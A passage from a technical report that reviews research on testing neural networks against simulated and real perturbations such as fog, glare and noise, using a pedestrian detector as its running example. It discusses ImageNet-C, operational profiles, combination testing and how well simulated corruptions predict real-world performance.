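where x is the original image, x′ is the altered one, and VIF (visual information fidelity) is an existing score for how much of the original's visual information survives. A value of 0 means that the alteration is invisible or improves the image, and a value of 1 means that nothing recognisable is left.

Hu and colleagues chose eight alterations using the CV-HAZOP checklist, including frost, blur from poor focus, and changes in brightness and contrast. About 2,000 people recruited online then saw pictures for 200 milliseconds each and decided whether they contained a car. Each alteration had 1,000 pairs of original and altered pictures, and each picture received five answers. Nobody saw the same scene twice. The researchers sorted the answers by Δv and used a statistical test to find the Δv at which people did significantly worse than on the originals.

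People's accuracy held up to a Δv of 0.84 for frost, 0.98 for poor focus and only 0.48 for random changes of colour. A second limit marks where people's answers begin to differ from those they gave for the original pictures, whether or not the answers are correct. For contrast, this limit was 0.28, although accuracy held up to 0.77. Accuracy can hold while answers change if the new mistakes and the new correct answers balance. Anyone reusing the limits should check them against the data, because for brightness the paper's text gives 0.80 and 0.86, while its table gives 0.87 for both.

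The limits also depend on the images. On a dataset of tiny, blurry images, the accuracy limit for frost dropped from 0.84 to 0.61, and the limit for JPEG compression from 0.94 to 0.60. A developer therefore cannot apply a limit from a paper to a different camera.

None of the 13 networks that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, but this result is less bad than it sounds. ResNet50, a widely used network, was correct on 99.53% of the original pictures and 99.08% of the noisy ones. The comparison was uncertain enough that ResNet50 could have passed only by scoring about one percentage point higher on the noisy pictures than on the originals, which would have put it above 100%. The experiment is therefore better evidence of which networks lose more accuracy under noise than of whether any of them is good enough.

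The larger experiment in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) is more informative about the gap between people and networks. In it, 7,718 people sorted pictures with 14 kinds of alteration into 16 categories, again after seeing each picture for 200 milliseconds. No network matched human accuracy over the whole range of Δv from 0 to 1, and the gap was widest for blur. But the three best networks were more accurate than the participants in very heavy Gaussian noise (Δv above 0.85).

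That last result is one reason not to use human limits as a ceiling on tests. A network may be able to work where people cannot, and the developer may need it to. If the ODD allows fog with 200 m visibility, the network has to find pedestrians in that fog even if volunteers looking at a screen do poorly. A limit based on a 200-millisecond glimpse may also be too lenient for a system meant to replace a driver, who watches a pedestrian for several seconds and sees him move.

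Human accuracy is also a poor guide to which perturbations affect a network equally. Shen and colleagues found no significant difference in how four kinds of image noise affected people's accuracy, and they suggest saving money by reusing the human results for one kind of noise for the others. But in heavy noise, networks did better with uniform noise than with Gaussian noise. A developer can reuse the human results, but should still test the network on each kind of noise that the camera produces.

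Another problem for the pedestrian detector is that Δv describes the whole image. A drop that covers a distant child changes only a small part of the frame, so it scores as a minor change. Δv is also unsuitable for geometric changes, such as camera tilt after a pothole. Human judgment is most useful for the narrower question of whether anyone could still give the correct answer for a particular altered frame. If several people with plenty of time cannot find the pedestrian, the tester should reconsider whether the frame belongs in the test.

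### How often each condition occurs

Shen and colleagues average accuracy evenly over all degrees of visual change, but they note that other weights may suit a particular application, such as more weight on heavy snow for a network used in the Arctic. Real conditions are rarely spread evenly. A person 40 m away keeps 55% of their contrast when visibility is 200 m and 89% when it is 1,000 m, so a miss rate "in fog" depends on how many of the foggy hours are close to the densest fog permitted. A test at that limit shows whether the network works in the worst permitted case. To estimate how many people the network will miss in a year, the developer also needs an operational profile, which describes how often each condition occurs in use.

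Software engineers used operational profiles long before neural networks became common. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, combine a profile with tests of robustness. They divide the possible inputs into small cells, each containing inputs so similar that they should have the same correct answer. For every cell i they estimate the probability Opᵢ that the next input falls in it and the probability λᵢ that the network gets such an input wrong. The overall probability of error is then

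λ = Σ Opᵢ · λᵢ.

This is the same weighted average as the overall miss rate M, with tiny cells in place of broad conditions such as rain.

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of how much the weights can matter. The inputs are points on a square divided into 62,500 cells. The network's error rate is 0.30% when every cell counts equally. It rises to 0.49% when the cells are weighted by the profile, because most errors lie near the boundary between the two classes, where inputs are also common. The paper reports an upper bound of 0.4899% on this second estimate, but its formula gives about 0.88% with the listed variance of 0.000004. The published bound makes sense only if the listed number is really a standard deviation.

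Photographs have far too many possible cells for this approach. For a simulated underwater robot that inspects pipes and other equipment, Dong and colleagues therefore compressed each image to eight numbers, estimated the profile from those, and tested a random sample of cells. The profile was fairly flat, so weighting by it made little difference. But the profile describes a simulated tank with six objects, so the operator of an offshore wind farm would need a new one.

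The method assumes that the collected data reflect actual use. Zhao and colleagues warn that this assumption often fails because developers tend to balance their training data so that the network learns every category well. If half the frames in such a dataset show fog, the developer chose that proportion, and it is not evidence of how often fog occurs. Estimating a profile does not require labeled images, so the developer can instead use weather records, data from similar products, or recordings from vehicles that carry the camera but do not yet use the network.

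These records have to measure frequency in the same unit as the miss rate. A weather station gives the share of hours with rain, whereas the miss rate applies to pedestrians in frames. If half as many people walk in the rain, using the share of hours will give rain too much weight. If a bus route is busiest at eight in the morning, the average over the whole day will understate low sun in winter.

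With a good profile, developers can reuse test results for a new place. In *Dependable Neural Networks for Safety Critical Tasks*, O'Brien, Goble and colleagues (2019) give the example of a network that engineers tested in Palo Alto and want to use in Seattle, where the weather is different. Their measure, ML Dependability, is the probability that a network completes its task without causing harm under specified conditions. They estimate it by reweighting the existing test results.

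O'Brien and colleagues tried this on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting a moving obstacle. In 100,000 tests, the robot succeeded 90.35% of the time, failed harmlessly 4.18% of the time, and hit the obstacle 5.47% of the time. They divided the conditions into 1,000 cells according to the obstacle's speed and starting time and the position of the goal. They then used the results in each cell to predict all three rates for four new mixtures of conditions, and every prediction was within two percentage points of the rate in new simulations.

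This is encouraging, but apart from some sensor noise, three numbers described everything that could vary in the robot's world. No such set of numbers fully describes a street, where two frames with the same rainfall and light can differ in the pedestrian's clothes, the background and the position of every drop. A pedestrian detector's miss rate "in rain" could therefore change between cities even if the amount of rain stayed the same. O'Brien and colleagues leave images for future work for much the same reason.

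Separating harmful from harmless failures is useful even without the formula. A miss is more dangerous on a wet road, where the vehicle needs longer to stop, so the developer may want to give extra weight to misses in rain.

### When a rare condition matters most

The table below compares two networks for the pedestrian detector under an assumed profile and under the actual conditions of use. All the numbers are invented. The shares refer to single-frame appearances of pedestrians within 40 m of the vehicle.

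| Condition | Assumed share | Actual share | Misses by network A | Misses by network B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 90% | 86% | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| Rain without low sun | 9% | 9% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Rain with low sun | 1% | 5% | 4% | 1% |

Under the assumed profile, network A misses 9 + 9 + 40 = 58 pedestrians in every 100,000 appearances. Rain with low sun accounts for only 1% of the appearances but more than two thirds of the misses. Network A still meets the thresholds set earlier, including the 4% threshold for drops and glare together. A random test would probably not reveal the problem either. In 1,000 random appearances, about ten would have rain and low sun, and the chance that network A detects all ten is 0.96¹⁰, or about 66%.

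*Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) raises the opposite concern, that testers who ignore the profile may use their testing resources on failures that hardly ever occur in use. Multiplying frequency by failure rate before deciding what to test or fix solves both problems. Halving network A's miss rate in rain with low sun would prevent 20 misses, compared with four or five for halving it in dry weather.

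Suppose the developer has to choose between the networks. Under the assumed profile, network B misses 64 pedestrians per 100,000 appearances, slightly more than network A, so the developer chooses A. But the developer took the profile from recordings spread evenly over the day, while the vehicles mostly run during the morning and evening rush. In use, rain with low sun makes up 5% of appearances, and network A misses about 218 pedestrians per 100,000, compared with 102 for network B.

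A smaller error in the profile would also have changed which network did better. If the extra share comes from dry weather, the two networks do equally well when rain with low sun makes up about 1.2% of appearances, barely more than the 1% the developer assumed. Few weather records are precise enough to tell those two figures apart. Network B is the safer choice because its total changes much less when the profile is wrong.

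## Experiments on perturbed test data

The miss rates for networks A and B are made up. To measure real ones before any vehicle has driven through a winter, the developer can copy some recorded frames, add fog, drops or glare to the copies, run the network on both versions and count the errors. The street, pedestrians and original lighting are the same in both versions, so any extra misses on the altered frames must come from the alteration.

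Comparing a network's performance on original and perturbed images isolates the effect of the perturbation only if the images differ in no other way. Software that adds fog might also compress the image when saving it, and the test would then measure the combined effect of fog and compression. The simplest safeguard is to pass the originals through the same software with the fog set to zero and use the resulting images as the baseline.

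### ImageNet-C and the mean corruption error

In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) created the standard experiment on perturbed test images. They started from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and altered its validation images with 15 types of "corruption", their word for a perturbation that degrades the image. The corruptions are three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, three weather effects (snow, frost and fog), and changes in brightness, contrast, shape, resolution and compression. Each type has five severity levels, so a network has to classify 75 altered versions of each image.

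Because everyone uses the same set, ImageNet-C, researchers cannot pick the corruptions on which their own network looks best. Hendrycks and Dietterich also discourage training on these corruptions, and they supply four others for use during development, including spatter on the lens. (All the images are lightly compressed JPEG files, so even the noise results include a little compression.)

For a network f, let E_f(s, c) be the share of images that it gets wrong under corruption c at severity s. Its corruption error is

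CE(c) = Σₛ E_f(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c),

where both sums run over the five levels, and AlexNet is a network from 2012 that serves as a common reference. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 corruption errors. Dividing by AlexNet's errors keeps the hardest corruptions from dominating the average.

Suppose a network misclassifies 20%, 25%, 32%, 41% and 52% of the images at the five levels of fog. These error rates add up to 170%. AlexNet's error rates average 81.9% over the same levels and add up to 409.5%, so the network's corruption error for fog is 170/409.5, or 41.5%.

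The calculation can also be reversed. The table below uses published figures for AlexNet and ResNet-50, and its last column is the product of the previous two. ResNet-50 misclassifies 23.9% of unaltered images.

| Corruption | AlexNet's average error | ResNet-50's corruption error | ResNet-50's average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 56.5% | 57% | 32% |
| JPEG compression | 60.7% | 77% | 47% |
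| Fog | 81.9% | 66% | 54% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 82.6% | 89% | 74% |

ResNet-50 has a lower corruption error for fog than for JPEG compression, but it misclassifies more of the foggy images. This is because corruption error is measured relative to AlexNet's error, which is very high in fog. A developer deciding whether a network works in fog needs the unnormalized error rate in the last column.

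A network may also have a lower error in fog just because it is more accurate in general. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore compare how much each network's error rises above its error on unaltered images. JPEG compression raises ResNet-50's error by about 23 percentage points and AlexNet's by about 17. On average over the 15 types of perturbation, ResNet-50's rise is 105% of AlexNet's, so they conclude that robustness in itself had barely changed between the two. This measure somewhat disadvantages accurate networks, because AlexNet already makes so many errors on unaltered images that its error has less room to rise. Some larger networks of the time still did better, such as ResNeXt-101, whose average rise was 80.1% of AlexNet's.

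Hendrycks and Dietterich made a companion test set for stability, in which an image changes slightly from one frame to the next. When the scale of the image changed, ResNet-18 switched its prediction between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time. A pedestrian detector with this weakness might detect a person, lose them and detect them again while the vehicle moves forward a metre.

Once the altered images exist, repeating the test on a new version of the network takes little more than computer time. A broad set of alterations can also reveal side effects of an intended improvement. For example, Hendrycks and Dietterich tried to make ResNet-50 more robust by removing noise from each image first. Its mCE rose from 76.7% to 82.1%, probably because the noise filter also removed fine detail from images that had no noise. A test with noisy images alone might have made the filter look successful.

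### Recent models, and averages that conceal a weakness

The best image models now do far better on ImageNet-C than ResNet-50. *DINOv3* (2025), which introduces Meta's general-purpose image model DINOv3, reports a score of 19.6 for that model, compared with 22.7 for Perception Encoder, 24.1 for DINOv2 and 30.0 for SigLIP 2 (lower is better). The results table doesn't make clear whether these are mCEs or plain error rates, but the progress is large either way. ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7%, and its 15 corruption errors imply a plain error rate of about 61%. If 19.6 is an mCE, DINOv3 gets roughly 15% of the altered images wrong, not much more than the 11.6% it gets wrong on unaltered images.

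The developer of the pedestrian detector can conclude little from this. This version of DINOv3 has seven billion parameters, probably too many for a vehicle's computer that has to process every frame. Also, fog is only one of the 15 types in the average. If ResNet-50 did as badly as AlexNet in fog, with an error of 82% instead of 54%, its mCE would rise only from 76.7% to about 79%.

*Later Is Better* (2026) studies networks that run faster because they process fewer pieces of each image. One small model classifies 42.2% of images correctly on average over 12 corruptions at the highest severity, but only 15.5% when the corruption is bit errors in the image data. Leaving bit errors out would raise the average by less than three points, but the 15.5% is the relevant figure for a camera with a faulty cable.

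In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) found an even larger gap between average and worst-case accuracy loss in vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. They tested open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters in 133 settings, each combining a type of image alteration with a level of severity. On one benchmark, Qwen3-VL-30B answered 90.7% of the questions correctly with the original pictures. Its accuracy fell by about 1.7 percentage points on average across the settings, but by 29.4 points in the worst one. Across the models, the most damaging settings were usually strong resampling, which changes the pixel grid, and elastic distortion.

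Severity also did not reliably predict difficulty. A strong reduction in brightness lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on average, while the mildest frosted-glass blur lowered it by 8.1. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) also reports that glass blur reduced the ImageNet accuracy of the model CLIP by 9.4%. For Saxena and colleagues, the mildest glass blur even did more harm than the strongest. They suspect that models which cut a picture into patches are sensitive to small rearrangements of pixels, but they did not test this. Part of the reversal may come from how they defined the levels, since the strength of a glass blur depends on more than one setting. A tester who runs only the strongest level permitted by the operational design domain (ODD) could miss such a weakness.

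Saxena and colleagues also asked the same questions without the pictures as a control. On a second, harder benchmark, Qwen3-VL-4B scored only 7.1 points higher with the pictures than without them, and its average score was slightly higher when the pictures were damaged. This improvement is weak evidence of robustness, because the model was hardly using the pictures. A pedestrian detector could likewise pass a test without recognizing pedestrians if it had learned to report a person at every zebra crossing and most test frames showed a person at a crossing.

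For the pedestrian detector, a generic set is therefore best used as a first check. ImageNet-C's 15 corruption types do not include drops on a windscreen, and its fog is a random cloud pattern that does not thicken with distance. The developer still has to test each row of the project's own table against that row's threshold. The developer also needs frames from real fog to check whether even carefully simulated fog predicts errors in real fog.

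### Combinations

The table for the pedestrian detector has one row that combines drops and low sun, but many other combinations are possible within the ODD. Ten perturbations, each either absent or at one of five levels, give 6¹⁰ settings, or about 60 million. Of these, 45 × 25 = 1,125 have exactly two perturbations present. If a computer processes 1,000 frames a second and each setting needs 10,000 frames, testing these pairs takes about three hours, while testing all the settings takes 19 years.

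The order in which software applies the perturbations can also matter, which would multiply the number of settings again. For a camera, physics usually fixes the order. Light passes through the fog, then through the drop on the glass, and then reaches the sensor, where noise arises. If a tester adds the noise before the fog, the simulated fog will wrongly fade the noise along with the street.

*TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) presents software that measures a network's accuracy under each perturbation alone and under every pair, then estimates its accuracy when three or more occur together. The user chooses the perturbations and severity levels that suit the application, for instance by limiting zoom to the range of the actual lens. To make the estimates, the software trains a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on the measured results. The user can then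 ask for the average accuracy over part of the range, such as all settings with blur above level 2 and brightness at level 5.

If perturbations acted independently, multiplying the accuracies under each one would be enough to estimate a network's accuracy under all of them. Arif and colleagues give the example of a network that is correct on 90% of inputs under one perturbation, 80% under another and 70% under a third, which they expect to be correct on 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%, under all three. This works only if the network is almost perfect on unaltered inputs. For a network that is correct on 82% of unaltered inputs, two perturbations that have no effect would give an estimate of 0.82², or 67%, instead of 82%. A better rule multiplies the fractions of the original accuracy that remain under each perturbation. The random forest doesn't depend on either rule, because it learns from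 the measured pairs.

Arif and colleagues tested the method on five tasks: handwritten digits, small photographs, objects in street scenes, traffic signs, and pairs of written questions that may or may not mean the same thing. With three perturbations there are 216 settings, and the software measured accuracy at 91 of them and estimated it at the other 125. More than 90% of the 216 errors were within 0.1 (10 percentage points of accuracy). Since the measured settings should have errors close to zero, as many as a sixth of the estimated ones could be off by more than that. Errors were smaller for averages over larger regions, with an overall error below 7%. In the region where all three perturbations were at level 3 or higher, the largest error was 0.109.

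It matters a great deal whether an estimate is too high or too low. Arif and colleagues define the error as the estimate minus the measured value, so a positive error means that the network is worse than estimated, but they call it pessimistic. The estimates may also be too high in the hardest settings. A random forest averages results from its training data, so it cannot predict an accuracy below the lowest one measured for a single perturbation or a pair. If three perturbations together are worse than any pair, the forest will overestimate the network's accuracy. Arif and colleagues recommend measuring a modest number of triples when such effects seem likely, which seems a sensible minimum for a pedestrian detector.

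Skipping the triples reduces the number of network runs by 58%. The software also stops a test early once the result has settled, which raises the reduction to between 62% and 83% for the image tasks but adds nothing for the written questions. All 216 settings for the questions took 47.3 hours, so even a 58% reduction is useful. However, the experiments covered at most four perturbations. With ten, the forest would have to estimate combinations of up to ten from results for one and two, and these experiments don't show that it can.

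Software engineers have an older way to reduce the number of combinations, the covering array, which is a small set of tests that includes every pair of levels of any two factors at least once. It works well for programs with many options, but with ten perturbations at six levels each (counting absence as a level), a typical test would apply about eight perturbations at once. Few street scenes would remain recognisable, and a developer learns nothing from a miss in an unrecognisable frame.

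TestifAI has the same difficulty on a smaller scale, since three perturbations that are each acceptable can together produce an unacceptable image. Arif and colleagues suggest filtering out such combinations with an automatic measure of how much the altered images differ from real ones. They judged street scenes generally valid up to a value of about 0.06. Among the small photographs, however, some identifiable and unidentifiable images had equal values, so a person still has to check some of the images.

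The software's averages also weight every setting equally, so they do not estimate performance in use. To estimate that, the developer has to weight the estimates for individual settings by the operational profile.

### Brain signals

The same experiment works for inputs other than images. In *When Certificates Fail*, Bindra (2026) tested networks that use signals from scalp electrodes to identify which of four movements a person is imagining. Such a network could let a paralysed person control a device. The data came from nine people, with separate recording sessions for training and testing. Without perturbation, the main network, EEGNet, was correct 59.4% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

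Bindra applied perturbations that resemble faults in use, including lost channels, sensor noise and time shifts, and compared them with optimised attacks. At the lightest setting, 0.1, losing channels lowered accuracy by 15.6 percentage points and changed 42% of the network's predictions. At 0.5, accuracy fell by 28.7 points with lost channels and by 30.9 with sensor noise. The largest time shift lowered accuracy by only 1.7 points. An attack of strength 0.25 lowered it by 25.7 points, so Bindra describes the damage from strong noise and lost channels as comparable to that from attacks.

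A setting of 0.5 for noise and one of 0.25 for an attack are not on a common scale, so the comparison depends on which strengths are paired. If the scales were the same, the attacks would do more damage throughout, with drops of 11.0 points against 2.7 for noise at 0.1, and 42.3 against 30.9 at 0.5. The strongest noise nearly reduced the network to guessing, whereas the strongest attack left EEGNet correct only about 3% of the time, far below chance, because an attack pushes the network towards wrong answers. The results support the more modest conclusion that ordinary faults can make this network almost useless without any attacker. A mathematical limit on how far its outputs could move held in every test but was too loose to guarantee correct answers.

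Bindra applied the perturbations after the software had cleaned and standardised the signals, and acknowledges that real noise enters earlier. Perturbing the raw signals instead could change some results completely. For example, halving the amplitude lowered the score by 29.6 points, but in a real device the standardisation step would largely cancel a uniform change in amplitude. Testers make a similar mistake when they darken finished camera frames, because a real camera would have lengthened its exposure in the dark. Wherever possible, perturbations should be applied at the point where they would physically arise, and all later processing should run as usual.

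### Patients' messages

Much of the testing of language models on altered text goes back to CheckList, a 2020 method that includes tests of stability and sensitivity.

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, used this approach to test whether the way patients write affects the medical advice they get from language models. They took 61 synthetic cases of cancer patients with questions and 147 health questions from Reddit, leaving out conditions tied to one sex. They used simple rules to add typing errors, extra spaces or exclamation marks, or to put the whole text in lower or upper case, and a small language model to swap or remove the patient's gender, or to make the tone uncertain or dramatic. GPT-4, two versions of Llama 3, and the medical model Palmyra-Med then answered the messages.

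Language models can give different answers to the same message, so some of the advice would have changed even if the messages had not been altered. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore gave each model the original messages several times to measure this background rate, and subtracted it from their results. The table gives some of these results, in percentage points above the background rate, for the question of whether patients should look after themselves at home. The last column covers cases in which the advice switched to self-care although clinicians had judged that the patient needed more.

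| Alteration | Advice changed | Wrong switch to self-care |
|---|---|---|
| Dramatic tone | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |

Typing errors changed the advice slightly more often than lower case did, but lower case led to more than twice as many wrong switches to self-care. A developer who only counted changed answers would therefore fix the less harmful problem first. Overall accuracy stayed about the same while these errors increased, so it would not have revealed the harm either. When extra spaces were added, the models also made about 7% more errors for women than for men.

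The results for spaces and lower case are the most convincing, since neither can change what treatment a patient needs. The results for tone are less clear, because a doctor might reasonably respond differently to a patient who sounds unsure about a symptom, and the dramatic versions were 10% to 15% longer than the originals. The same small model rewrote the messages and sorted the answers into categories, although Gourabathina and colleagues checked its work by hand. They plan to repeat the experiment with alterations written by people.

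In a second experiment, the models had to diagnose 1,333 cases, in some versions by talking to a simulated patient. All seven alterations reduced accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points. Oddly, changes as different as swapped gender, extra spaces and capital letters had nearly equal effects. Gourabathina and colleagues interpret their results as fragility to almost any change, but an unnoticed difference between the original and altered runs would produce the same pattern. Passing the original text through the alteration software without changing it would help distinguish the two explanations.

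All four models are old as of late 2026, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. But the experiment is easy to repeat, and a clinic that wants to use a newer model could run it on its own patients' messages before any patient relies on the model's advice.

### From wrong answers to harm

If the model wrongly switches its advice to self-care, the error may do no harm when a nurse reads every reply before it goes out, but may be dangerous when nobody does. Offline tests count the model's errors but leave out the nurse's review. For the pedestrian detector, they leave out later frames, other sensors, the planning software and the brakes.

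Suppose the network misses 4% of pedestrians when there are drops on the windscreen, which just meets its threshold. A drop that covers a distant child in one frame may still cover her in the next nine, so the network could miss her ten times in a row. If misses were independent from frame to frame, the chance of this would be only 0.04¹⁰, or about one in a hundred trillion. To check whether misses persist, the developer can add a drop to recorded video, keep it in place on the glass across frames, and measure how long each miss lasts.

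Even video is limited, because a recording does not respond to the network's output. If the network detects a pedestrian who is not there, a real vehicle may brake, and its camera will record a different scene from the one in the file. If the network detects a real pedestrian half a second late, the recording cannot show whether the vehicle would have stopped in time. To test this, the developer needs a closed-loop test, in which the network's output controls the vehicle.

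## Comparisons of simulated and naturally occurring perturbations

Those experiments used software to simulate fog, drops and glare, so the results do not show whether the real conditions would cause as many errors. Researchers investigate this by comparing the same networks' scores on simulated and real perturbations. They usually summarise the comparison with the Pearson correlation, r, which is 1 if the paired scores lie on a rising straight line, 0 if they have no linear relationship, and −1 if they lie on a falling straight line.

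Published correlations range from below zero to more than 0.9. Much of this disagreement comes from what the researchers counted as robustness.

### Effective robustness

A network that is more accurate on ordinary images is usually more accurate on difficult ones too. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave et al., 2020) gives the example of two networks. The first has an accuracy of 80% on ordinary test images and 75% on a shifted test set, while the second has 90% on the ordinary images and 76% on the shifted ones. The second network is more accurate on the shifted images, but it lost 14 percentage points and the first lost only 5.

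To separate robustness from general accuracy, Taori and colleagues took 78 standard networks, which nobody had tried to make robust, and fitted a curve β that predicts accuracy on the shifted images from accuracy on the ordinary ones. The effective robustness of a network f is then

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is its accuracy on the ordinary images and acc₂ its accuracy on the shifted ones. Suppose the curve predicts 70% for a network with an ordinary accuracy of 80%, and 80% for one with 90%. The first network in the example then has an effective robustness of +5 points, and the second has −4. (The curve is a straight line on a scale of log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the accuracy. On this scale, going from 98% to 99% counts as much as going from 50% to 67%.)

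A network can have high effective robustness and still be a poor choice. Taori and colleagues tested versions of ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial perturbations. On one set of video frames, these versions scored 4.3 points above the curve on average, but their accuracy was 8.5 points lower than that of the ordinary ResNet-50. The training had reduced their general accuracy so much that the curve predicted very low accuracy for them.

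### Simulated corruptions and natural image sets

Taori and colleagues tested 204 networks under 213 conditions. Most of the conditions were simulated, including several adversarial attacks and 38 corruptions, many from ImageNet-C. They also used seven natural shifts, which are sets of unmodified photographs or video frames that differ from ImageNet. For example, ImageNetV2 is a new set of images collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure, and ObjectNet shows objects in a variety of scenes.

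If simulated tests are a good substitute for natural ones, networks with high effective robustness on the simulated tests should also have it on the natural ones. For ImageNetV2, the correlation was 0.24 with the average over corruptions and −0.05 with the average over adversarial attacks. The table below gives correlations for five of the natural shifts, calculated slightly differently in the paper's appendix.

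| Natural shift | All corruptions | Gaussian blur | Simulated fog | Adversarial attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.14 | −0.04 |
| ObjectNet | 0.06 | −0.07 | 0.07 | −0.19 |
| Single video frames | 0.60 | 0.67 | −0.04 | 0.30 |
| Worst of several neighbouring frames | 0.65 | 0.47 | −0.59 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet-A (images chosen because ResNet-50 misclassified them) | 0.02 | −0.05 | 0.02 | −0.12 |

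No simulated test predicted robustness to all the natural shifts. Robustness to adversarial attacks was a good predictor of whether a network stayed correct across neighbouring frames, but a poor predictor of robustness to ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. Robustness to simulated fog was a poor predictor for almost every natural shift, and it correlated negatively with robustness across neighbouring frames. The networks trained against adversarial attacks may explain this negative correlation. They are unusually stable from frame to frame, but Taori and colleagues note that they perform badly when contrast is reduced, which is the main effect of fog.

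Even a moderate correlation does not mean that training on the simulated perturbation helps. Changes in brightness were among the better predictors for ImageNetV2, but networks trained on images with altered brightness had no substantial effective robustness there. The correlation also depended on the file format. It was 0.34 when Taori and colleagues changed the brightness in memory and 0.56 when they used the compressed files published as ImageNet-C.

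A ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, two methods that alter the training images in many ways, had an average accuracy of 58.3% on the simulated corruptions, compared with 41.6% for the ordinary ResNet-50. On ImageNetV2, the specially trained network scored 0.08 points below the curve, about what a standard network of the same accuracy would achieve. The ordinary ResNet-50 was 0.77 points below, so the special training may have helped a little, but far less than it did on the simulated corruptions.

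These results are weaker evidence against simulated weather than they appear, because none of the seven natural shifts tests robustness to weather. ImageNetV2 contains ordinary photographs, and there is no strong reason to expect a network that classifies foggy images well to do well on them. Almost all the networks were also within about two points of the curve for ImageNetV2, so the correlation of 0.24 is based on very small differences, some of which may be due to chance.

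### Choosing corruptions that predict better

The choice of corruptions also affects the correlation. *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) measures how much each pair of 40 corruptions overlaps, meaning how much training on one improves a network's performance on the other. It then groups corruptions with similar patterns of overlap into six categories. Five roughly correspond to spatial changes, blurs, lighting, fine-grained artefacts and colour distortions, and the sixth is a mixture.

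Next, they made thousands of random selections of corruptions and correlated the results of 21 networks on each selection with their results on five natural image sets. Selections of six corruptions had an average correlation of 0.668 when they came from two categories, 0.694 when they came from three, and 0.716 when each came from a different category. Selections of 18, with three from each category, averaged 0.748. Correlations were lower for selections that drew unevenly from the categories. Among selections of 12, the average fell from 0.740 for the balanced ones to 0.680 for the least balanced.

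For comparison, ImageNet-C and its companion set for stability, ImageNet-P, had average correlations of 0.702 and 0.650. Six corruptions from six different categories were therefore slightly better predictors than the 15 in ImageNet-C, seven of which are kinds of noise or blur. On ImageNetV2, however, both existing sets did better than the balanced selections, a result that Laugros and colleagues could not explain.

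All these correlations are much higher than the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found, partly because Laugros and colleagues measured robustness as the plain drop in accuracy. They consider this fair because they checked that the networks had comparable accuracy on ordinary images. But their networks range from ResNet-18 to a large ResNeXt-101 pretrained on a very large collection of images, and Taori and colleagues report accuracies of 69.8% and 84.2% for these two on ordinary images. If the larger network loses less accuracy on every test, simulated or natural, this alone will produce a high correlation.

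The advice on balance is the useful part for the pedestrian detector. Five kinds of image noise and one kind of fog would make a poor general test, because noise would dominate the average. Laugros and colleagues chose their balanced selections to predict performance on a mixture of sketches, artworks and photographs, so these selections cannot replace the project's own table of perturbations.

### Street scenes in real weather

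Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, made a comparison much closer to the pedestrian detector's task. They measured the mean IoU of segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes in ordinary weather from cities in Germany and neighbouring countries. For the simulated test, they applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions to Cityscapes images at severity level 3 of 5. For the real one, they used ACDC, a dataset of similar streets in fog, rain or snow, or at night.

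| Simulated perturbation | Real images | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all 15 | ACDC as a whole | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues call the first correlation very strong and conclude that simulated corruptions are a reliable proxy for real ones when comparing networks. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a larger benchmark from the same group, includes the comparison and also concludes that researchers need not photograph such conditions. This second conclusion is too strong, because a correlation of 0.759 leaves about 42% of the variation in the real scores unexplained, and in the same experiment scores under simulated fog predict scores under real fog poorly.

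The result for brightness is weak because the corruption makes images lighter, while night makes them darker. The ImageNet-C fog ignores distance, so it hides near and distant cars equally. The frost corruption overlays a semi-transparent photograph of frost on the image. This is no closer to the physics of fog, yet it predicted performance in real fog better than the fog corruption did. The name of a simulated perturbation therefore does not reliably indicate the natural conditions for which it predicts performance.

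The correlation for fog is also imprecise. The study lists 26 combinations of network design and feature extractor for Cityscapes. If these were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation would run from about −0.04 to 0.65 for fog and from 0.72 to 0.94 for snow. Fog was probably a worse predictor than snow, but it could be anything from useless to fairly good. The real uncertainty is larger because many of the networks are closely related, such as six sizes of one model.

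Agnihotri and colleagues did not test fog that thickens with distance or match the strength of their simulated fog to the visibility in the ACDC images. The pedestrian detector's developer can do both with the formula for contrast and distance. The result might be much better, but only a comparison with real fog can show whether it is.

### Why the results differ

Raw scores can be highly correlated solely because some networks are better than others at everything. The four networks below are invented, and all numbers are percentages or percentage points. To keep the arithmetic simple, the expected score is 10 points below the clean score in simulated fog and 20 points below it in real fog.

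| Network | Clean | Simulated fog | Real fog | Above expectation, simulated | Above expectation, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 52 | 39 | +2 | −1 |
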